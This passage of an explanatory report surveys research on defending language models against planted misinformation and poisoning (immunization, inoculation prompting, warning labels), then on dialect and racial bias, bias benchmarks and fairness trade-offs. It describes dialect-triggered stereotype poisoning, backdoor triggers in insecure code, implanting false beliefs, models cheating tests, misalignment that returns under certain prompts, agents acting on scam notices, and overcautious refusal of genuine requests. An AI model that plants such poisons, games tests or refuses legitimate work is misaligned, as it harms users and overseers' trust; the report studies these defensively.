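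Established sources can also be reliable on some subjects and not on others. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that a single rating for each outlet misses this. A model trained with source tags has some advantage, because it predicts each token from both the source and the preceding text. It can learn that a site reports football accurately but repeats rumours about vaccines. To learn this, it needs enough of the site's articles on each subject, so the shortage of text from small sites becomes a bigger problem.

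### Answering without a tag

The cooldown restores normal performance on untagged prompts, but it may also weaken any resistance the model has learned. If the final documents include the same mixture of true and false claims, training again pushes the model to match their overall frequencies, which pulls the probability of "183" back towards 0.2 in the bushfire example. A developer could use only well-checked documents in the last phase, but this would require the kind of screening that tags were meant to make less necessary.

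Alternatively, the developer's software could add a trusted address to every prompt without the user seeing it. On a test of common-sense questions, Gao and colleagues found that the model scored 60.9 percent with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com, 53.6 percent with that of a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, and 54.7 percent with no address. The choice of address can therefore affect accuracy, but they did not test planted claims or study how fine-tuning the model into a chatbot changes the effect.

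Even a perfectly chosen tag gives the model little information in a data void. If the news agency in the example never wrote about the fires, the training data doesn't show what it would have said, and the training loss does not directly limit the probability of "183" after the agency's tag. The model has to generalise from other subjects and other sources, and the forum's false number may be the only one it has learned.

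## Training on labelled falsehoods

A source tag leaves the model to infer which claims are false, but a developer who knows a claim is false can label it as false in the training data. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose fine-tuning models on a small number of false claims, each paired with a correction. They call this model immunization, by analogy with a vaccine that contains a weakened germ.

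### A claim and its correction

In a training example for the Australian bushfire story, the prompt might be "Did police arrest 183 arsonists in New South Wales?" The reply would be "No. That number covers everyone who faced legal action of some kind. Police charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose."

Developers usually compute the fine-tuning loss on the reply alone:

L = −Σ log p(reply token | the prompt, the earlier reply tokens)

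The model then reads the false claim but is trained only to produce the correction. If the loss covered the prompt too, training would also make the model more likely to write the claim. Raza and colleagues do not specify which tokens their loss covers. They want training to penalize a model for agreeing with a false claim. The loss above does this indirectly, because making "No" more likely after the question makes "Yes" less likely.

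The method has four rules. Labelled falsehoods should make up 5 to 10 percent of the fine-tuning tokens, and truthful material the rest. Every falsehood needs a clear label and a correction. Until fine-tuning, the developer quarantines the falsehoods in a separate, human-reviewed collection, because a false claim that leaks into the ordinary data without its correction poisons that data. The collection should be diverse, with generated examples to fill gaps in what fact-checkers have covered.

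### Results on new false claims

Raza and colleagues tested the method with 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had judged false, though their appendix gives the number as 1,847. They mixed these with 30,609 truthful examples, so the false claims made up 5 percent of the examples, which may differ from their share of tokens. They fine-tuned four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, which took about two hours per model on a single GPU. The rejection rate for 200 false claims held out of training rose from 45.8 to 76.0 percent.

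These 200 claims were new to the models, which matters because one correction does little against a campaign under the simple counting formula. If 250 documents state a falsehood and five state the truth, a sixth true document lowers the probability of the falsehood only from 0.980 to 0.977. Immunization is therefore useful mainly if it generalizes to claims that nobody has corrected yet, and the result suggests that it does to some extent.

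But the protection was weaker when models trained on health claims were tested on false claims about other subjects. Raza and colleagues think that models learn the persuasive language of misinformation as well as its false facts. If immunization works by training a model to recognise such language, it may not help against a plainly worded sentence that gives the wrong number of arrests.

Models might generalize better from labels more informative than "false". For *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) worked with fact-checkers to build MALINT, a set of English texts labelled with the malicious intent behind them. Language models detected disinformation better on six datasets in seven languages when they analysed intent before judging a text. This "inoculation" happens in the prompt and doesn't change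 the model's parameters, so it doesn't show whether training on intent labels would help.

Raza and colleagues also compared doses of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent, and they recommend 5 to 10 percent as the best balance between truthfulness and general ability. In an earlier version of the paper, they gave a 5 percent dose to GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its truthfulness score rose from about 60 to 78 percent, and its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 85 to 84 percent.

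Raza and colleagues did not test whether immunized models wrongly reject true claims. A model that answered "No" to everything would reject all 200 false claims, and a test of general knowledge might not reveal a milder bias toward rejection. If users asked about nine true claims for every false one, and a model rejected 76 percent of the false claims and only 10 percent of the true ones, more than half of its rejections would be wrong. They acknowledge this risk and warn that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all.

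### Acting on a distrusted notice

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of mistake and measured what models do as well as what they say. They generated 196 false notices from fictional organisations, on topics such as account passwords, payments and changed schedules, and paired each with a genuine notice. A model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice required. The model had simulated tools for submitting forms, sending payments and messages, and adding calendar events.

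The five models often acted on notices they had just rated as untrustworthy. Among notices rated 3 or lower, they took the harmful action in 27 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was the most careful. It refused every false request involving credentials or payments, but carried out 48 percent of those about logistics, even though it had rated these notices 1.7 on average.

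The model acted on notices it distrusted partly because the user had explicitly asked it to. When users only forwarded the details and left the decision to the model, harmful actions on distrusted notices fell from 67 to 27 percent, though legitimate actions also became less common. Adding spelling mistakes and other signs of a scam lowered the average rating by almost one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. Tian and Rizoiu similarly found that a model's decisions can stay wrong after truthful correction. A higher rejection rate like the one Raza and colleagues measured may therefore do little to make a model's actions safer.

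A short warning about fraud in the prompt reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. In Gemini it cut them from 29 to 7 percent, but it also cut correct handling of genuine notices from 89 to 48 percent. Kanaan and colleagues also tried warnings that included misleading examples and refutations, but these worked no better than the plain warning.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Kanaan and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones, computing the loss only on the reply. They trained the models to respond to genuine notices with the requested action and to false ones by taking no action, followed by a fixed sentence calling the message a likely falsehood or scam. A matched control received the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices.

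They then tested the models on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checking archives and scam text messages, and on 203 genuine requests. The table shows the percentage of requests each model carried out. For the trained models, the figures are averages over three training runs.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on genuine notices only | Trained on false and genuine notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, attacks, rating first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 |
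| Llama, attacks, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 |
| Gemma, attacks, rating first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 |
| Gemma, attacks, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 |
| Llama, genuine requests, rating first | 97.5 | 99.5 | 96.6 |
| Llama, genuine requests, no rating | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Gemma, genuine requests, rating first | 97.5 | 99.3 | 83.9 |
| Gemma, genuine requests, no rating | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

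Training on genuine notices alone, which served as the control, made both models more willing to carry out attacks. Comparing results with the control shows how much the false notices contributed, but it overstates the benefit to a developer. Llama's harmful actions fell by 70 points compared with the control and by 50 compared with the untrained model.

The protection was much weaker when nobody asked the model for a rating first. Llama still carried out 71 percent of the attacks, and its results varied so much between training runs that the difference from the control could be zero. Gemma carried out 44 percent. Users don't normally ask an assistant to rate each message, so these figures are probably closer to ordinary use, unless a developer builds the rating request into the product.

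The rating question also seems to have made the trained Gemma model more cautious in general. It failed to carry out 16 percent of genuine requests with the question, compared with 1 percent without it. Combining the question with a warning in the prompt reduced harmful actions further, to 13 percent for Llama and 7 percent for Gemma, but correct handling of genuine requests fell to 76 and 72 percent. Kanaan and colleagues advise against combining the two.

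It is not clear what the models learned to recognise. In the one training pair the paper prints in full, the false notice announces that a university is closing and that students will lose their financial aid unless they reapply by 5 p.m. that day. The genuine notice invites students to sign up for a volunteer fair. A model could tell these apart by urgency alone, and would then refuse a genuine message about an urgent deadline. The training and test requests also used the same tools. Kanaan and colleagues did not check whether the training affected the models' general abilities.

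### The missing experiment

Both studies test how a model handles a false claim in its prompt. Neither tests whether an immunized model would resist learning a false claim from later training, although the comparison with a vaccine suggests it would. No published study appears to have immunized a model and then trained it on poisoned data. Raza and colleagues recommend using only vetted data for any training after immunization, so they do not rely on immunization to protect the model at that stage.

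There are reasons to doubt that the effect of immunization would last. In experiments by Churina and colleagues, further training that contradicted well-established facts largely overrode what models had learned in pretraining. The effect of a few thousand corrections would probably be no more durable. Immunization also trains a model to answer questions about dubious claims, while poisoned documents usually state their claims as plain fact. A model could therefore learn false claims from the documents without losing the habit of debunking.

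Slocum and colleagues ran an experiment that is fairly close to immunization. Before implanting false facts in a model, they trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining how the implanting works. The model adopted the false facts just as strongly as it did without this preparation. However, the blog post described a technique, whereas immunization gives a model many examples of false claims and their corrections.

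A direct test would immunize one copy of a model and give another copy the same amount of truthful fine-tuning. Both would then train on the same documents, which would contain new, unlabelled falsehoods. If the two copies adopted those falsehoods equally often, immunization would protect only against false prompts.

### Warning labels on false documents

Labelling a falsehood does not necessarily stop a model from learning it. Slocum and colleagues began each generated document with a one-sentence warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false statements. These warnings weakened the model's belief in the most outlandish claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked directly, the model easily identified the documents as false.

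This is consistent with the results on immunization, because the two methods train the model to write different things. When a document begins with a warning, all the text after it still supports the falsehood, and the loss falls as the model gets better at producing that text. In an immunization example, the model learns to produce the correction. A developer who wants to include a rumour in the training data will therefore probably get better results from a thorough rebuttal than from the original post with "false" written above it.

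One instruction did prevent the false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues generated conversations in which the assistant treated the false facts as true, and before each one they placed an instruction that listed these facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer stated the false facts as true. They suggest that the model learned the falsehoods as part of a role it had been told to play, so its ordinary answers did not change. The same approach was less effective when the model was trained on documents instead of conversations.

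### Requesting the bad behaviour during training

Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues), turned this idea into a general method. The developer leaves the bad examples unchanged but adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour. After training, the developer drops the instruction, and the model behaves badly much less often than it would after ordinary training on the same examples.

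Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half included the instruction. The trained model reliably answered in French.

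The likely explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. A language model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model gives a token in a training example probability p, training pushes that token's score up with a strength proportional to 1 − p. For example, if the model would start a reply in Spanish with probability 0.01, training on a Spanish reply pushes the score up with a strength of 0.99, and the change affects other conversations too. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.95, the strength is only 0.05, about a twentieth as much.

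Tan and colleagues found some support for this. They first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a similar test with a character called Alice, who used capitals. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases.

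In the fifth case, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programs that cheat by passing only the test they are given. None of their instructions made this model cheat before training, but the instructions still reduced cheating afterwards, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked against flattery in a mathematics task, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. A further obstacle, described in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), is that instructions often fail to draw out harmful behaviour at all, possibly because the original model refuses to comply.

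The method can work without anyone knowing which examples are poisoned. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 samples of insecure code, each with a trigger in the prompt, with 6,000 samples of secure code. Every sample got the same instruction, which described an assistant that turns malicious only when the prompt contains an unusual token. This largely disabled the trigger. Instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective, so the developer still had to guess what kind of attack to expect.

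Planted misinformation makes that guess harder. An instruction to give the false number of arson arrests has to state or at least suggest the number, and a developer who knows the number can usually search for the posts and delete them. A vaguer instruction, such as to repeat popular rumours, might cover claims the developer doesn't know about. But it would make a new falsehood more probable only if the model could already guess the rumour, and neither paper tested this.

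Instructing a model to state falsehoods may also have side effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used 12 recent events for which a model strongly preferred the true outcome. The training data included instructions to answer as if a false outcome were true and never to admit that it was false. This led to misalignment, meaning bad behaviour well beyond the subject of the training. The instruction to conceal the falsehood as well as state it may be part of the problem. According to the paper, correct updates can look false to a model whose knowledge is out of date, so the problem could also arise when a developer teaches a model real news.

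### Behaviour that comes back

Inoculation makes a behaviour less common in ordinary use, but the model can still produce it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied training data that led models to identify themselves as Hitler. After inoculation with one instruction, none of the models did this when they received no special instruction. When they were given the inoculation instruction again, they did it 90 percent of the time, and slight paraphrases also brought the behaviour back. With a different inoculation instruction, misaligned answers to other questions fell only from 11 to 6 percent. Some harmless-looking instructions, including one to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, raised the rate again.

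*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained a model with instructions containing an invented word for a quarantined setting. On one set of questions, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 when the prompt gave no hint of such a setting, but rose to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.51 for quarantine. Even a negated version of the original instruction often brought the behaviour back.

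It may be hard to predict which prompts will revive a behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that do so most strongly put the model into an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted revival better than similarity in wording or meaning did, so a tester who tries only paraphrases of the instruction could miss some prompts that revive the behaviour. The study covered two behaviours in one family of models and did not establish that the internal state causes the effect.

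For misinformation, some of this is desirable, since a model should be able to describe the arson rumour when asked about it. The danger is that the model might also repeat the rumour when asked for something else, such as a story or a news report set during the fires.

### Toxic text in pretraining

These methods mostly concern fine-tuning, but keeping some bad text in pretraining may also help. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on different proportions of clean and toxic text. The models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first, but toxicity was also more clearly separated from other features in their internal states, which made it easier to suppress.

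Li and colleagues suppressed toxic output with techniques such as inference-time intervention, which shifts a model's internal state as it generates text. After this step, the models trained on toxic text offered a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability than those trained without toxic text. Anyone who used the pretrained model without this step would get the more toxic version.

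The toy models of Ravfogel and colleagues likewise needed some falsehoods in training to separate true from false. But insults are easier to recognise by their wording than false claims are, so a model could learn a clear internal feature for toxicity without learning a comparable one for false claims, such as a wrong number of arrests. The toxicity experiment is therefore stronger evidence for keeping some toxic text in the training data than for keeping planted falsehoods.

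### Compared with removal

Mistakenly flagging clean text does less harm with inoculation than with deletion. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) added the instruction only to examples that a filter had flagged, in six fine-tuning experiments on behaviours such as flattery and dangerous medical advice. Wrongly flagged clean examples made comparatively little difference, but bad examples the filter had missed increased the unwanted behaviour at every error rate tested. A developer who uses inoculation can therefore set the filter to flag more text, while one who deletes flagged text has to weigh each additional bad example caught against the good text lost. With either method, bad examples that the filter misses can still affect the model.

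Removing a fabricated story is still better if it has no other value and the developer can find nearly all the copies, because no prompt can then bring the claim back. Inoculation makes more sense when an example also contains something worth learning, such as the capital letters in the Spanish answers.

Corrections are cheap compared with checking a corpus. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid their annotators, checking 1,611 claims would cost about $12,000. Raza and colleagues used claims that fact-checkers had already checked. But professional fact-checkers work mostly in widely spoken languages and on stories that have already attracted attention, so existing corrections are scarcest for the neglected subjects where planted claims are most likely to succeed.

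Removal and correction also work well together, particularly in a data void. Suppose 250 documents contain a falsehood and none contains the truth. Deleting 225 of them leaves the probability of the falsehood at 1, because nothing contradicts the remaining 25. Adding 100 documents with the correct account instead lowers it to 250/350, or 0.71. Doing both lowers it to 25/125, or 0.2.

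## How models learn discriminatory patterns

Many discriminatory patterns contain no false claim that a correction could rebut. A model can learn to discriminate against a group from false statements about it, skewed representation of it, accurate records of its unequal treatment, or proxies for membership such as dialect, name or postcode. A large corpus probably contains all four, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

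Screening and corrections can work on false statements about a group, as they can on other misinformation. Stereotypes are harder to check because they are usually vague. For example, a fact-checker can look up how many people were charged over a fire, but not whether a group is "lazy".

Skewed representation means a group appears too rarely in the data, or mostly in one kind of context. African American English, which has its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers, is a well-studied case. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite findings that it makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major training corpora, and that quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. This leaves models with little text from which to learn how its speakers write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open models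 the beginning of a tweet in the dialect and a choice of two continuations. All six tended to prefer the one in standard American English, a preference that can arise even when the training data contains no hostile sentences.

### Records that are accurate and misleading

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people offend at the same rate, 10 percent, and each offender commits one offence. Police patrol Group A's neighbourhood more heavily, so they record half of Group A's offences but only a quarter of Group B's.

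| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who offended | 100 | 100 |
| Offenders with a record | 50 | 25 |
| Share of the group with a record | 5% | 2.5% |
| Offenders without a record | 50 | 75 |
| Share of people without a record who offended | 5.3% | 7.7% |

A model that treats police records as a measure of how often people offend infers that Group A offends twice as often as Group B. Fact-checking doesn't correct this mistake, because every record is true. The training loss doesn't correct it either, because 5 percent for Group A and 2.5 percent for Group B are the best possible predictions of what the records contain. More records from the same police would only make the model more confident in the mistake. The model would also be wrong about people with clean records, because among them, members of Group B are more likely to have offended.

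Dividing each recorded rate by the share of offences that police record gives the true rate, 10 percent in both groups. But the records don't contain that share, so somebody has to estimate it from another source, such as an anonymous survey. The error can also grow if police use the model to plan patrols. If they then recorded 60 percent of Group A's offences and 20 percent of Group B's, the new records would show a threefold difference.

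Deleting group labels from the records does not solve the problem if a proxy remains. If 5 percent of Group A and 2.5 percent of Group B have a record, and Group A makes up 80 percent of a northern postcode and 20 percent of a southern one, with Group B making up the rest, then the share of people with a record is 4.5 percent in the north (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2.5) and 3 percent in the south. A model that sees only postcodes still learns more than half of the original gap. It also now overestimates the risk for members of Group B who live in the north.

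### Stereotypes planted behind a dialect

Language can be a proxy too, and an attacker can exploit this. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) added up to 200 poisoned examples to Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned small models on the result. The poisoned examples paired prompts in African American English with hostile replies based on common stereotypes. The dialect was the trigger, so its speakers could set off the attack just by writing as they normally do.

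The researchers then gave the models prompts in African American English and the same prompts in standard English. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scored the toxicity of the replies. Each cell of the table lists the score for African American English first, followed by the score for standard English. The poison rate is the share of training examples that were poisoned.

| Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
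|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *About 4,000 examples in total* | | | | | |
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 / 0.3 | 5.3 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 1.7 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 5.5 / 1.1 |
| 40 | 1% | 8.0 / 1.8 | 3.4 / 1.2 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 10.8 / 9.5 |
| 200 | 5% | 23.8 / 11.5 | 35.1 / 4.5 | 2.5 / 2.1 | 14.5 / 4.9 |
| *About 15,000 examples in total* | | | | | |
| 50 | 0.33% | 1.0 / 0.6 | 16.6 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 10.1 / 4.3 |
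| 100 | 0.66% | 4.4 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 1.2 | 12.2 / 6.3 |
| 200 | 1.31% | 66.1 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 1.8 | 24.1 / 1.9 | 20.0 / 0.5 |

With 200 poisoned examples, every model gave more toxic replies to African American English than to standard English, whichever training set it had. The results were otherwise erratic. The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 16.6 after 50 poisoned examples but only 2.4 after 200, lower than its score with no poison. It was more toxic than the 1-billion-parameter model in three of the six poisoned conditions and less toxic in the other three, although Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. The table gives no margins of error, and the larger training set has no unpoisoned control.

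Abbas and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether replies to prompts in the dialect reflected any of ten stereotypes. It found them in 72 percent of the larger Llama's replies at a 5 percent poison rate, often in replies that Detoxify had scored as harmless. But for Qwen the figure stayed between 32 and 42 percent whether the training data contained 4 poisoned examples or 200, and there is no figure for an unpoisoned model to compare it with. The researchers had also used GPT-4o to generate the poisoned examples. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much the poison changed the models' replies.

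The experiment shows that a few hundred examples can tie hostility to a dialect in models of up to 7 billion parameters. It does not establish a reliable minimum number of examples or whether the effect would survive further training on clean data.

### Prejudice that nobody planted

Ordinary training data had already produced a similar pattern. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise, a sociolinguistic method in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. Without mentioning race, they gave language models texts in African American English or standard English and asked about the writer. Many of the texts were pairs with the same meaning, such as one that began "I be so happy" and another that began "I am so happy".

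The 12 models tested, which included versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures measure an association and don't predict real verdicts. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

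Hofmann and colleagues found that language models were much more positive about African Americans when the prompt named the group than when it only included text in African American English. GPT-4's strongest associations were all favourable in the first case and all unfavourable in the second. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the open stereotypes, those about the named group, rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had been trained on human feedback. The favourability of the hidden stereotypes, those prompted by dialect, barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice.

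Hofmann and colleagues think this happened because developers knew to look for open racism. Filters and human feedback removed much of it, but common feedback datasets had no examples teaching a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

### Newer models

Later tests mostly support the finding about dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 35 pairs of texts that differed only in dialect and asked yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of 31 percentage points. Sixteen were less likely to call the writer intelligent, with an average gap of 18 points across all 19 models. The largest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone. A model could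 reasonably learn that many workplaces expect standard English, but that doesn't explain the judgements about intelligence. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Törnberg also tested 211 short biographies in which only the name changed, and the hiring result was reversed. Every model favoured Black names over white ones, by 3 points on average, and Arab names by nearly 8. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected because auditors can easily spot a lower score for a Black-sounding name. Less publicised stereotypes remained, with 18 of the 19 models rating people with Black names as less self-disciplined. But most name effects were small, and only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

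The type of hint may explain why other studies disagree about hidden bias. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found about 40 percent less bias when questions hinted at a group through cues such as names than when they stated the group explicitly. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) hinted at each group through characteristics associated with it and found the reverse in 11 models. Models that seemed unbiased when a question stated the group showed substantial stereotypes when the question only hinted at the group, most of all for caste.

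Later training has not removed all open prejudice either. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven German dialects. Telling a model that someone writes in a dialect such as Bavarian produced more bias than showing it a text in that dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with African American English. Naming the dialects widened the gap between the scores when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated two tweets side by side, but narrowed it when DeepSeek-V3 rated the tweets separately.

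Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, whose test named a racial group, but the later study named a dialect. Training that discourages insults about African Americans may not necessarily change what a model associates with the name of a dialect.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison of models before and after this kind of training, using two versions of Llama 3 70B with the same pretraining. After training, agreement with openly racist associations fell from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. In an indirect test, which had the model pair the words "black" and "white" with good or bad things, biased pairings rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. The trained model seemed to treat these words as colours. When the researchers instead used names associated with each race, the rate was 38.5 percent, below the 50 percent expected by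 chance. The rise is therefore uncertain evidence of greater prejudice against people, though Sun and colleagues argue that the model's safeguards fail because it doesn't recognise that race is involved.

The tests suggest that later training greatly reduced open prejudice against well-known racial groups and sometimes reversed it in hiring decisions based on names, but left much of the open and hidden prejudice attached to dialect. Training models to react to a group's name can also cause new problems. Haq and Saldías found that two open models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but almost none when the request was phrased in African American English.

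### What the common tests measure

Researchers use several kinds of test for discriminatory patterns, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Paired-sentence tests compare the probabilities a model gives to a stereotype and an alternative. In *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), a sentence about a group can continue with a stereotype, its opposite or something unrelated. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite, so the ideal is 50. A model that chose at random would also score 50, so the test also checks that the model rates the related continuations as more likely than the unrelated one.

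*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. A sentence can be more probable simply because it contains a common name such as John, so the test compares the probability of the words that the two sentences share, given the words that differ. The ideal score is again 50, and three widely used models of the time scored between 60.5 and 67.

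An average of 50 can hide strong prejudices that point in opposite directions. These tests also measure probabilities, which may not match what a chatbot writes or decides, and both rely on stereotypes supplied by people in the United States. Some pairs are poorly constructed. One in CrowS-Pairs contrasts "mentally ill people" with "white people", which are not alternatives to each other. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined both tests and two others, and found that such benchmarks often lack a clear statement of what they measure.

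*BBQ* (2021), a set of 58,492 questions, tests a model's answers instead of the probabilities it assigns to sentences. A question might describe a teenager and a pensioner setting up a new phone, then ask who needed help. The correct answer is "unknown", and choosing the pensioner counts as a stereotyped answer. A second version adds a sentence that shows who needed help, to test whether a stereotype overrides the evidence. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes the scoring, which combines accuracy on each version with bias scores from −100 to 100, where 0 means the answers lean neither toward nor against stereotypes.

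BBQ names the groups explicitly, so it can miss prejudice triggered by a dialect. A model can also do well on the ambiguous questions by learning to answer "unknown" whenever a question mentions two groups, though the second version would reveal this if the model answered "unknown" there too. Recent models answer "unknown" so consistently that BBQ barely distinguishes between them.

Counterfactual tests change only the group, or a cue to it, and compare the outputs. Kondapally and colleagues define the gap over N pairs of texts as

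gap = (1/N) × Σ |score for standard English − score for African American English|

If one pair differs by +1 and another by −1, the average difference is 0 but the gap is 1. The gap therefore detects unequal treatment that cancels out on average, but it doesn't show which group does worse or whether the model treats both groups equally badly. Changing only one attribute is also hard, because a name can suggest someone's age or social class as well as their race. Sometimes the output should change, as with medical advice that depends on a patient's sex.

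The results also depend on the format and wording of the test. Kondapally and colleagues found much larger gaps when models compared two texts than when they rated each separately. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models favoured non-white candidates when a job advertisement used inclusive language and penalised them when it used phrases about cultural fit.

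*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) ran ten tests of gender bias on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. The direction of the bias also varied, with models mostly favouring women when forced to choose a candidate but tending to show traditional stereotypes in freely written text. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, so the study could have missed weak agreement. Still, a developer who reduces one score has little reason to assume that the others have improved.

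### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Better tests would not settle every disagreement, because reasonable definitions of fairness can contradict each other. Suppose a model flags loan applicants who are likely to miss payments. In each group, it correctly flags 80 percent of those who will miss payments and wrongly flags 20 percent of those who will pay on time. The error rates are equal across groups, but the base rates (the shares of people who will miss payments) differ.

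| Out of 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will miss payments | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Will pay on time | 50 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40 of 50, or 80% | 16 of 32, or 50% |

A flag is right four times out of five in Group A but half the time in Group B. The developer could make flags correct equally often in both groups by wrongly flagging only 4 people in Group B, so that 16 of the 20 flags there would be correct. But then 5 percent of the reliable payers in Group B would get a flag, compared with 20 percent in Group A, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

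The general formula shows why. If b is the base rate, t the share of people who will miss payments that the model flags, and f the share of reliable payers that it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = tb / [tb + f(1 − b)]

If t and f are the same in both groups but b differs, the result also differs unless the model makes no false flags or no correct ones. Similar arithmetic applies to the people it doesn't flag. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states the general result that groups can have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions only if their base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a version for scores such as "30 percent risk". It also shows that giving both groups the same average score conflicts with calibration when base rates differ.

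People can reasonably disagree about which kind of fairness matters more. An applicant who pays on time cares about how likely they are to be wrongly flagged, while a lender wants a flag to indicate the same risk for everyone.

The base rates may be wrong. In the policing example, both groups offend at the same rate, but the records show 5 percent for Group A and 2.5 percent for the other group. A model that predicts the recorded rates will look perfectly calibrated when tested against those records, even though it wrongly predicts that Group A is twice as likely to offend.

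## Training methods that reduce discriminatory patterns

The next-token loss does not penalize a model for using a pattern that helps prediction, even if the pattern leads it to treat people unfairly. A developer who wants to weaken such a pattern has to change the training text, reweight the examples, or retrain the finished model. All three methods have lowered scores on tests of stereotypes, but there is much less evidence about how they change a model's decisions about people.

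### Swapping the groups

Suppose 100 sentences in a corpus mention a nurse, and 90 of them refer to the nurse as "she" and 10 as "he". Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds a copy of every sentence with the gendered words swapped.

| Training text | "she" | "he" | Probability of "she" with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
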